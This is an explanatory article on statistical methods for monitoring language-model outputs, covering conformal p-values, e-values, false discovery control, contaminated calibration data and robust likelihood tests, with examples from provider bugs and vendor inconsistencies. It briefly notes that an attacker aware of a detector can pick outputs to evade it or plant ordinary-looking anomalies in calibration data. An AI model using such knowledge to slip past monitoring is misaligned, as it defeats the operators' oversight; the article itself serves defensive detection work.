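# Guarantees for detecting anomalous or manipulated AI outputs when normal behaviour is only partly known

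## The detection problem and what a guarantee means

Anomaly detection for AI outputs is the statistical problem of deciding from a model's outputs whether the system behind them is working as intended. A detector is a rule that takes one or more outputs and returns either an alarm or no alarm. It can err by flagging outputs that are fine or by passing outputs that are not. A guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often one of these errors happens, and it holds only under stated assumptions.

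Some of those assumptions concern normal behaviour, which nobody can fully describe for a deployed language model. One prompt has many acceptable answers, users change what they ask, and engineers change the software and hardware that run the model. Outputs vary even with the deliberate randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a provider runs a model as advertised, cites an experiment that sent one input through the same software 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding is a major cause. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how busy the server is.

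### Faults, substitutions and tampering

An abnormal output can have different causes. Faulty software may corrupt the output of the right model. The provider may be serving a different model from the one it advertises, or an altered copy, such as one with weights stored at lower precision (quantized) to save money. Or an attacker may have changed the outputs on purpose. The cause affects how often a detector will catch the problem, because an attacker may know how the detector works and choose outputs to evade it, which a bug can't do.

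Karvonen and colleagues motivate their work with two incidents. One took place in August and September 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They describe it as a single bug, unnoticed for weeks, that kept the likeliest tokens from being sampled and so led to stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) tells a messier story, with three overlapping bugs:

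- From August 5 a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It touched 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- On August 25 a misconfiguration began giving high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The Thai and Chinese characters came from this.
- A change to the token-selection code, deployed at about the same time, set off a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

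Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms.

The other incident concerns Kimi K2. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the model's weights, so any hosting firm can serve it. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of the model's tool calls (its requests to outside software). In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI complained that performance was inconsistent across vendors and that there was no easy way to check it.

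The evidence doesn't support reading this as cheating. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a later account from the same company, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to misused decoding settings, the parameters that control how randomly a model picks its words. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a debugging report from a widely used serving engine, advises users to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that convert a conversation into the model's input format. An outdated template and a secretly quantized model can both lower a tool-calling score, so when a statistical alarm shows that outputs don't fit the account of normal behaviour, someone still has to find the cause.

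### Null, false-alarm rate and power

The normal distribution of outputs, which statisticians call the null, is the probability distribution of outputs when the system works as intended. ("Normal" here does not refer to the bell curve.) When the exact distribution is unknown, statisticians instead use a set of distributions that all count as normal, called a composite null.

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a detector flags a normal output or batch. Power is the probability that it flags an anomalous one, and the miss rate is one minus the power. A guarantee at level α, say α = 1%, means that the false-alarm rate is at most α under every distribution in the null, including the one that produces the most false alarms.

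Suppose a checkable feature, such as a malformed tool call, occurs in 10% of normal outputs and 50% of anomalous ones. A detector that flags every output with the feature has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a power of 50%. If the operator knows only that the normal frequency is between 8% and 12%, the null hypothesis is composite, and the operator can guarantee only that the same detector's false-alarm rate is at most 12%.

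Detectors that pool several outputs also need an assumption about how the outputs relate to each other. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is often enough. Outputs are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables. Both are "no" with probability 1/8, both are "yes" with probability 1/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 3/8. The variables are dependent, because a "no" on one raises the chance of a "yes" on the other from 1/2 to 3/4, but they are still exchangeable, because the two mixed outcomes are equally likely.

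### P-values, e-values and a bet against the null

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the data, that has probability at most p of falling at or below any level p under every distribution in the null. Flagging whenever the p-value is at most α therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. One common type, the conformal p-value, is computed by ranking a new output's anomaly score (which is larger when the output looks less normal) among the scores of outputs believed to be normal.

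An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null, with an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that e-values are named for a constraint on an expectation, and p-values for a constraint on probabilities. They consider the two related, partly because each can be converted into the other. For instance, the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value.

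The standard example of an e-value is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an output under the anomalous distribution divided by its probability under the normal one. In the running example, an output with the feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one without it has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The average under the null is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1, which satisfies the definition.

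*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains e-values through a betting game. A statistician starts with one dollar and, before each output arrives, stakes all their money on a bet whose payoff is an e-value. If the null is true, every bet is fair or worse, so the statistician can't expect to make money, however they design the bets or choose when to quit. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the null is false. In the example, each output with the feature multiplies the money by 5, and each output without it nearly halves the money.

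Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, turns this into a guarantee. Write K for the running product of the e-values, that is, the bettor's current wealth. Then, under any distribution in the null,

P(K ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the bettor quits the first time K reaches 1/α. If the chance of this were greater than α, the expected wealth on quitting would exceed α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible with fair bets and a starting stake of one dollar. With α = 1%, the alarm goes off at 100 dollars, and if the system is normal, the chance of reaching that amount is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Three outputs in a row with the feature are enough to set off the alarm, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If half of all outputs now have the feature, the bettor typically reaches 100 dollars after about ten outputs.

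The e-values must be successive, meaning that each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen before it. Chugg and colleagues warn that a series of e-values, each valid at its own fixed time, may not have this property, because an analyst could stop at whichever one came out largest.

A composite null makes it harder for the bettor to make money, because the bettor in effect plays against every normal distribution at once and may report only the smallest of the resulting fortunes. If the operator knows only that the normal frequency is between 8% and 12%, and the true figure is 12%, the old bet with payoffs of 5 and 0.56 is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The bet returns about 1.09 dollars per dollar on average, and over fifty normal outputs the expected wealth grows to about 70. Setting the payoffs for 12%, at about 4.17 and 0.57, fixes this by keeping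 the average return at or below 1 across the whole range. But the money then grows more slowly against the same anomaly, and the detector needs nearly a fifth more outputs.

### The limit set by overlap

The overlap between normal and anomalous outputs limits every detector, however well designed. Total variation distance (TV) measures this overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same output. In the example, the event "the feature is present" has probability 10% under one distribution and 50% under the other, so TV is 0.4 for a detector that sees only the feature.

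"The detector raises an alarm" is itself an event. Its probability under the anomalous distribution is the power, its probability under the normal one is the false-alarm rate, and the two can differ by at most TV. Rearranged, this gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states the bound for detectors that separate human from machine text and credits it to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. A suitable likelihood-ratio test reaches the bound. When TV is 0.4, the false-alarm and miss rates on a single output sum to at least 0.6. Flagging every output that has the feature reaches this minimum, with 10% false alarms and 50% misses. An operator can cut false alarms to 1% by flagging a random tenth of the outputs that have the feature, but power then drops to 5%, the highest that any rule using only the feature can reach at that false-alarm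 rate.

Larger batches reduce both kinds of error when the outputs are i.i.d. With ten outputs, a detector that flags the batch when three or more have the feature has a false-alarm rate of about 7% and a miss rate of about 5.5%. With twenty outputs and a threshold of six, the two error rates add up to about 3%. *On the Possibilities* notes that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast in the number of i.i.d. samples. But *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a plain-language account of the same mathematics, cautions that the bound alone doesn't guarantee that errors shrink to zero as the amount of text grows. Strongly dependent outputs may add very little information.

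When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, it could have shifted the overall distribution of responses by a total variation (TV) distance of at most 0.008. A detector that looked at one randomly chosen response could therefore raise an alarm at most 0.8 percentage points more often with the bug than without it.

### Rare anomalies

When anomalies are rare, even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are anomalous, a detector with that rate and 90% power flags 90 of the anomalies and about 10,000 of the 999,900 normal outputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same power, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one normal output in 11,000.

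It therefore matters whether a guarantee applies to each output or to the monitor's whole run. When there are many outputs, a false alarm rate of 1% per output produces more false alarms than people can review. Ville's inequality supplies a far stricter guarantee, that the chance of the monitor ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

### What each guarantee has to assume

We can bound the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the anomalies, by calculating how probable an alarm is under each distribution in the null. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a test of random number generators. Fair coin flips rarely compress well, so a test can run the generator's bits through an ordinary compression program such as zip and count how many bits it saves. Two raised to the number of bits saved is an e-value, so saving ten bits gives an e-value of 1,024. The false-alarm guarantee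 holds whether or not the faulty generator resembles zip's implicit model of the data.

Unlike a false-alarm rate, a detection rate can be stated only for a specific alternative. Ramdas and Wang define power as the probability of rejecting the null under such an alternative. Any detector that doesn't flag every possible output will always miss a source that produces only the outputs it leaves unflagged. A source very close to the normal one is nearly as hard to detect, because power can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two sources. A claim to catch 95% of anomalies therefore applies to a particular set of anomalies, so it is worth asking which anomalies it covers.

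For the same reason, the absence of an alarm can mean very little. A bet that always returns exactly the stake is a valid e-value, but it never raises an alarm, whatever the model does.

### Four kinds of partial knowledge

What an operator can promise about false alarms depends on what is known about the null. Four situations come up in practice.

Often the operator has only a sample of normal outputs, called a calibration set when it is used to choose the alarm threshold. The operator does not need a formula for the distribution of normal outputs, but the guarantee depends on new normal outputs being exchangeable with the sample. It weakens when deployment conditions drift away from those in which the sample was collected.

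Sometimes there is a model of normal outputs and a stated bound on its error. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, include every distribution within a TV of ε from the model in the null, and control false alarms for all of them. They widen the anomalous hypothesis by the same ε, so ε has to be less than half the TV between the normal and anomalous models, which means below 0.2 in the running example. At 0.2, the normal and anomalous frequencies could both be 30%, and no test could tell them apart. The test takes ε as given, so someone has to justify its value separately.

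A verifier may also know the seed, the starting value that completely determines the pseudo-random numbers a language model uses to pick tokens. With the seed and the model's weights, the verifier can repeat the draw. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then matched exactly. This narrows the null from a broad distribution over possible answers to nearly a single answer, which makes it much harder for an anomaly to pass as normal.

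The fourth kind of knowledge is a list of legitimate configurations, such as the graphics chips and serving programs that a provider may use. Each configuration has its own distribution of outputs, and together these distributions form a composite null. Drawing up the list takes judgment. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used serving program deviated from the reference about as much as deliberately reducing numerical precision did, and they left it out of their main pool. Even without it, the hardware in the pool varied enough that their standard score could not detect a small error in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. When verifier and provider used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error.

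## Setting an alarm threshold from samples of normal outputs

When an operator has only a sample of normal outputs, such as responses logged while the system was working well, split conformal outlier detection can turn it into an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. It has four steps:

1. Use one part of the sample to build an anomaly score. Any rule that assigns a number to an output will do, from a word count to a neural network.
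2. Set aside n other normal outputs as the calibration set, and compute their scores.
3. When a new output arrives, compute its conformal p-value: p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the output if p is at most α.

Araz and Spannowsky (2026) prove the guarantee for particle-physics data in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, and the same proof applies to model outputs. Suppose the new output is normal and exchangeable with the n calibration outputs, and all n + 1 scores are ranked from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, because reordering exchangeable data doesn't change their joint distribution. A score in place R has p = R/(n + 1), so p is at most α only when R is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability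 at most α. The guarantee still holds when scores tie, because the formula puts the new score in the last of the tied places, which can only raise p.

With n = 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the detector flags a new output when its score is higher than the tenth-highest calibration score. The probability that a normal output ranks in the top ten of the 1,000 scores, including its own, is exactly 1%.

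The proof's only assumption about the score is that the operator fixed it before looking at the calibration set. A score of pure random noise therefore also gives a 1% false-alarm rate, but it flags only 1% of anomalous outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal methods. The calibration outputs have to be separate from the ones used to build the score because a score fitted to particular outputs tends to rate those outputs as too ordinary. New normal outputs would then look strange by comparison, and the false-alarm rate would rise.

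Exchangeability fails if users start asking for different things, or if the calibration outputs come in clusters from the same few conversations. Weighting the calibration scores can correct for some shifts in what users ask. As a check, Araz and Spannowsky point to the p-values of fresh outputs that are certainly normal. These should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from sampling noise, and a clear departure is direct evidence that exchangeability has failed.

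### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If that set contains unusually few high-scoring outputs, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets when the outputs are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties. For each calibration score, there is some probability that a new normal output scores higher. These probabilities behave like 999 independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the detector's false-alarm rate is the tenth smallest of them. The rate therefore follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. About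 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%, and one in twenty gives a rate above roughly 1.6%. The standard deviation relative to the mean is about 1/√(nα), or 32% here, so halving it takes four times as many calibration outputs.

An operator who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. With 999 calibration outputs, flagging only scores above the fifth-highest keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate then drops to 0.5%, and the test loses some power to detect anomalies.

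That adjustment works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues developed a correction that holds for every threshold at once, so the operator can pick one after seeing the scores or pass the p-values on to another statistical procedure. They choose increasing bounds b₁, b₂, ..., bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on. They then replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the corrected p-values are valid at every level simultaneously, and they are independent of each other given the calibration set.

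Many lists of bounds are possible, and the choice affects how small a p-value can be. A standard inequality for estimating a whole distribution adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 when n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, so no output can reach the 1% level. Bates and colleagues instead use bounds that are tight for small p-values, the ones that trigger alarms. With the same n and δ, these bounds raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

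In the running example, the same correction with δ = 10% flags only scores above the fourth-highest, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.4%. This stricter threshold also catches fewer anomalies, and how many fewer depends on the score. Suppose normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% then catches about 75% of anomalies, and one with a rate of 0.4% catches about 64%.

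### How low the false-alarm rate can go

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the value an output gets when it scores higher than all n calibration outputs. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% therefore needs at least 99,999 calibration outputs. With fewer, p can't fall to the 0.00001 threshold, so the guarantee still holds but the detector never raises an alarm.

Calibrating on 99,999 normal outputs gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001% only on average across calibration sets. The threshold is then the highest calibration score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. One calibration set in twenty gives a false-alarm rate more than three times that average. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.001%, the operator needs about 300,000 normal outputs.

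Bates and colleagues acknowledge that conformal p-values may be less powerful than likelihood-based methods, especially when anomalies are strong but rare. A likelihood-based method can use a formula to rate an output as a one-in-a-billion event, while a conformal p-value is calculated only from the observed outputs. They recommend conformal methods when clean data are available but accurate models are not.

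### Testing many outputs at once

When an operator screens a large number of outputs, the false discovery rate is often a more useful target than the false-alarm rate. It is the expected share of flagged outputs that are normal, counted as zero if the detector flags nothing. A false discovery rate of 10% means that, on average, reviewers spend no more than a tenth of their time on false alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, introduced in 1995, is the usual way to control the false discovery rate. The operator sorts the p-values of m outputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate, and flags the first k outputs. With m = 1,000 and q = 10%, flagging only one output requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, while flagging twenty requires twenty p-values of at most 0.002.

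Here is a rough argument for why this works. If the list has k outputs, the cut-off is kq/m, and a given normal output's p-value falls below it with probability at most kq/m. Each output on the list makes up 1/k of it, so each normal output adds at most kq/m × 1/k = q/m to the expected false share. There are at most m normal outputs, so the total is at most q. The full proof must also account for k depending on the p-values, which is easy if they are independent.

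Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new output looks more anomalous. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two normal outputs is 1/(n + 2). They also prove that a higher p-value for one normal output makes high p-values for the others more likely. Earlier work had shown that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence, so the guarantee still holds here. The proof assumes that normal test outputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. Araz and Spannowsky note that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for a thousand outputs, gives a guarantee without any assumption about dependence.

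The guarantee limits the average share of false signals across many lists, so a single list can exceed the target. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a search through 200 candidates, ten of them real signals, with a target false share of 10%. The procedure flagged all ten real signals and two false ones, so a sixth of that list was wrong. Over 2,000 repetitions at each target level, the average false share stayed at or below the target.

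The size of the calibration set still matters. In the earlier example with 100 anomalies among 1,000,000 outputs, a list of 100 at q = 10% can include only outputs with p-values of at most 100 × 0.1/1,000,000 = 0.00001. P-values this small again require at least 99,999 calibration outputs, even if the score separates anomalies from normal outputs perfectly.

Some tests raise too many false alarms when all their p-values come from the same calibration set. Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch contains any anomalies by adding up −2 log p over the batch and comparing the total with what independent p-values would produce. Sharing a calibration set of size n gives every pair of p-values a correlation of 1/(n + 2), and these small correlations add up in a large batch. Bates and colleagues calculated that for large samples, with a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a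 test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual average rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%. For a batch of ten and a calibration set of 1,000, the same formula gives an average of about 5.1%, so the problem mostly concerns large batches. They also give a corrected cut-off that restores the average rate to 5%.

An operator may also tolerate a few bad outputs in a batch. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, extend the batch tests to this case. Their null hypothesis is that the share of anomalies is at most some tolerated level, such as 5%. One version of their test counts how many conformal p-values in the batch are large. They designed the tests for buyers of training data who want to reject suppliers whose data differ too much from their own. They also prove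 that Benjamini-Hochberg can be applied across many suppliers.

### What the stronger guarantee cost in experiments

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 operators, each with 1,000 calibration points and 100 test sets. Anomalies made up a tenth of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. Ordinary conformal p-values kept the rate within the target on average, but too many individual operators exceeded it. With the corrected p-values, at δ = 10%, at least 90% of operators stayed within the target.

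They then repeated the comparison on seven standard data sets, including credit card payments and mammograms, using an off-the-shelf anomaly score and a target of 20%. None of the data came from language models. The table gives the false discovery rate that nine out of ten simulated operators stayed below, and the average power.

| Data set | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, corrected | Power, ordinary | Power, corrected |
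|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction barely reduces power where the score separates anomalies well, as on Shuttle, but it removes more than three-quarters of the power on Digits. On ALOI, both methods satisfy their guarantee on false discoveries but find no anomalies.

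Testing batches instead of single points recovered much of the loss. With batches of ten and a stricter target of 10%, tests using the corrected p-values detected 81.4% of the anomalous batches on Digits and 33.4% on Mammography. The operator then knows which batch to look at, but not which outputs in it are anomalous.

### Anomalies in the calibration set

So far the calibration set has contained only normal outputs. Logs from a deployed model will usually include some bad ones that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such contamination usually makes the detector too cautious. Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ normal outputs and n₁ anomalies, and let F be the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the alarm threshold. They prove that

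false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F).

If the score separates anomalies from normal outputs well, most of the anomalies lie above the threshold, so F is well below 1 − α and the false-alarm rate is lower than α. The stray anomalies in the sample rank highest, so a new output has to score higher than some of them to be flagged.

Anomalies in the calibration set can severely reduce the detector's power. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration outputs (2%) are anomalies and the score is perfect, so that every anomaly scores higher than every normal output. With a clean calibration set, the detector would catch every anomaly. With the contaminated set, the threshold, which is the tenth-highest calibration score, belongs to an anomaly, and a new anomaly of the same kind scores above it with probability only 10/21, or about 48%.

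The false-alarm guarantee fails when the anomalies in the calibration set score lower than normal outputs, which can happen if the score is poor or if someone chose the anomalies to look ordinary. The increase in false alarms is limited as long as the score itself doesn't change. If all 20 anomalies score below every normal output, the threshold is the tenth-highest of 979 normal scores, and the false-alarm rate is 10/980, or 1.02%. The formula gives the same figure when F = 1.

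If an operator tries to fix the power loss by deleting the highest-scoring calibration outputs as presumed anomalies, the threshold will be too low, because some of the deleted outputs will be normal ones that happen to score high. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image data sets with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. At 3% contamination, deleting the top 3% of scores raised the actual rate to 2.7%.

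The Label-Trim method has a person check the highest-scoring calibration outputs and delete only the confirmed anomalies. With 50 checks and 3% contamination, it raised power by 52% relative to using the contaminated set, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.0%. Removing every anomaly would have raised power by 55%. At 5% contamination, Label-Trim raised power by 79%, compared with 96% for removing every anomaly, because 50 checks no longer found them all. The proof that Label-Trim approximately preserves the false-alarm rate requires the number of checks to be at most α(n + 1), where α is the target false-alarm rate and n is the number of calibration outputs. At α = 1%, 50 checks therefore require at least 4,999 calibration outputs. In one experiment, the method still worked when the number of checks exceeded this limit.

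If the operator uses the same 50 checks on a random subset and keeps only the outputs confirmed as normal, there are at most 50 calibration outputs. The smallest possible p-value is then about 2%, so a detector with α = 1% never raises an alarm.

### When there is no separate normal sample

Sometimes the operator has no calibration set and must learn what normal scores look like from the batch being tested, most of which is presumably normal. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, found a limit on how well this can work. They assume that normal scores follow a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, and that up to k of the n scores are anomalies that can take any values. They use as a benchmark the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure run with the true bell curve.

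If k is much smaller than n/log n, a simple method matches the benchmark for large n. It estimates the centre of the bell curve by the median of all scores, and the width from the typical distance to that median. A few anomalies barely move a median, however extreme they are. The method then runs Benjamini-Hochberg as if these estimates were exact.

If k is much larger than n/log n, no method can both control the false discovery rate and match the benchmark's power in every case, because two different explanations can fit the same batch. The normal scores might follow a narrow bell curve, with anomalies filling out the tails, or a wide one, with anomalies elsewhere. Outputs in the tails are anomalies in the first case and normal in the second, and the batch doesn't show which case is true. Roquain and Verzelen prove that if a procedure keeps the false discovery rate low enough in all such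 cases, then in at least one of them it has at least a 40% chance of finding no anomalies, even though the benchmark almost always finds many.

For a million outputs, 1/log n is about 7%. This is only an order of magnitude, because the theorem shows how the limit scales as n grows but does not give the constants. Roquain and Verzelen do, however, warn against estimating the null blindly when around 10% of the data are anomalous. If the variance is known and only the mean has to be estimated, the limit rises to n/√(log n), or about 27% of a million outputs, again ignoring constants. The limit also depends on the shape of the null. For a Laplace distribution of known width, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, a method can match the benchmark as long as the share of anomalies shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

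These are worst-case results, and a particular batch may be much easier. Roquain and Verzelen suggest computing a range of bell curves compatible with the data, given an upper bound on the number of anomalies, and running the procedure with each. If the list of flagged outputs hardly changes, the operator can have some confidence in it. A clean calibration set is better because it lets the operator measure directly how widely normal outputs vary.

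### Guarantees on misses

To bound the miss rate, an operator also needs information about anomalies, and the most direct source is a sample of them. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) applies the reasoning used for false alarms to a set of labelled anomalies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that the error rate is below ε for all but a fraction δ of the samples the operator might have drawn. With 59 labelled anomalies, setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 avoid the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalies is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

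The operator now has one threshold that keeps false alarms low and another that keeps misses low. If normal and anomalous scores are far enough apart, the false-alarm threshold is the lower of the two, and any cut-off between them satisfies both guarantees. If the scores overlap too much, the false-alarm threshold is the higher one, and outputs that score between the two are ambiguous. Li and colleagues let the detector abstain on these.

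Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, manage without labelled anomalies. They use a clean sample and a second, unlabelled sample in which a fraction a of the items are anomalies. For any score x, let F₀(x), Fₐ(x) and Fₘ(x) be the shares of normal outputs, anomalies and the mixed sample that score at most x. Then Fₘ = (1 − a)F₀ + aFₐ, and so

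Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − a)F₀)/a.

The operator can estimate every term on the right side of the formula except a, and Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound on a is enough. The formula then gives the distribution of anomaly scores, and the operator sets the threshold so that only a small share of anomalies fall below it.

The method needs large samples when anomalies are rare, because they barely change the mixed sample and dividing by a small a magnifies the sampling error. By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, if 10% of the mixed sample is anomalous, about 315,000 items in each sample are enough to estimate the miss rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If 1% is anomalous, the number rises to about 35 million. These figures come from a general inequality, and smaller samples may be enough in practice. The method also gives no guarantee on false alarms, and a poor score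 will produce a great many.

Both guarantees cover only future anomalies from the same distribution as those in the sample, so they don't apply to a new bug or an attacker who changes methods.

### An application to hallucinations

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibration sample to detect hallucinations, meaning factually incorrect answers from a language model. Before choosing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens and high when it spreads probability across many. Villani and colleagues expect entropy to rise when a model makes something up.

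To calibrate the test, a person or another model labels a set of answers as faithful or hallucinated. Villani and colleagues pool the token entropies of the faithful answers and record, for each value, the fraction of tokens at or below it. For a new answer, they look up this fraction for the answer's average token entropy and for its highest, multiply the two fractions and take the square root. The result, the Calibrated Entropy Score, lies between 0 and 1, and the test flags answers that score above a threshold. The test needs only one answer and its token probabilities, whereas methods that check whether several answers agree need at least five answers.

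Villani and colleagues prove that the pooled distribution converges to the true one as the number of faithful answers grows, and that both error rates shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Both proofs assume that the token entropies within a faithful answer are i.i.d. given its length. They concede that this doesn't strictly hold but expect it to be approximately true. The proof that the test catches long hallucinations also assumes that these contain tokens with higher entropy than any token in a faithful answer could have.

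Even if the assumptions hold, the bound on false alarms is weak for short answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a threshold corresponding to an average entropy one unit above the faithful mean, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 2.5% for an answer of 256 tokens, 16% for 128 tokens and 87% for ten tokens. Computing entropy from only the few most probable tokens narrows its possible range and tightens the bound.

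The practical case for the method therefore rests on measurements. Villani and colleagues tested it on ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, using 500 responses for each combination. They report that it detected hallucinations better than any other method that uses a single answer and no access to the model's internals, and that its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate several answers. They also found that the entropy distributions of faithful and hallucinated answers still differed in shape after they removed the difference in means. These results show how well the score ranks answers on those benchmarks, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate for a new deployment.

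Conformal p-values could limit the false-alarm rate however the tokens within an answer depend on each other, because only whole answers would have to be exchangeable. The operator would compute the Calibrated Entropy Score for a further set of faithful answers, not used in building the score, and rank each new answer's score among theirs. With 999 such answers, flagging scores above the tenth-highest would again give a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average, for ten-token answers as well as long ones.

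## Testing against an approximately known distribution

An operator with a probability model of normal outputs isn't limited by the size of a calibration set, and can raise an alarm at a single output to which the model assigns a near-zero probability. But nobody can check a probability of one in a billion against a realistic amount of data, and the plain likelihood-ratio test fails badly when such a probability is wrong.

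Suppose the models of normal and anomalous outputs differ only on one garbled string. The normal model gives it a probability of one in a billion and the anomalous model gives it one in 10,000, so a single appearance multiplies the bettor's money by 100,000. Suppose also that the string actually turns up in one normal output in 20,000, perhaps because some users paste in damaged text. The normal model is then wrong by a total variation (TV) distance of only 0.00005, yet a monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% has a 63% chance of a false alarm in its first 20,000 outputs. The bets are no longer fair, because on normal outputs they return about 6 dollars on average per dollar staked.

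The opposite mistake reduces the test's power. If the anomalous model wrongly assigns an output a probability near zero, a single occurrence of that output can wipe out the bettor's winnings.

### Huber's clipped ratio

*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) repaired the test by enlarging both hypotheses. In one version, under the normal hypothesis, an output comes from the normal model P₀ with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary unknown source with probability ε. The anomalous hypothesis modifies the anomalous model P₁ in the same way. Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the two models give to a particular output.

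The test has to cope with the worst source. On the normal side, that is a source producing only the outputs that look most anomalous, the ones with the highest ratios p₁/p₀. The extra probability makes these outputs less surprising under the null, which lowers their ratios until they all equal some constant c″. On the anomalous side, the worst source produces the outputs with the lowest ratios and pulls them up to a constant c′. All other outputs keep their original ratio. Huber's test is therefore the ordinary one with the ratio clipped at both ends:

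clipped ratio = max(c′, min(c″, p₁/p₀)).

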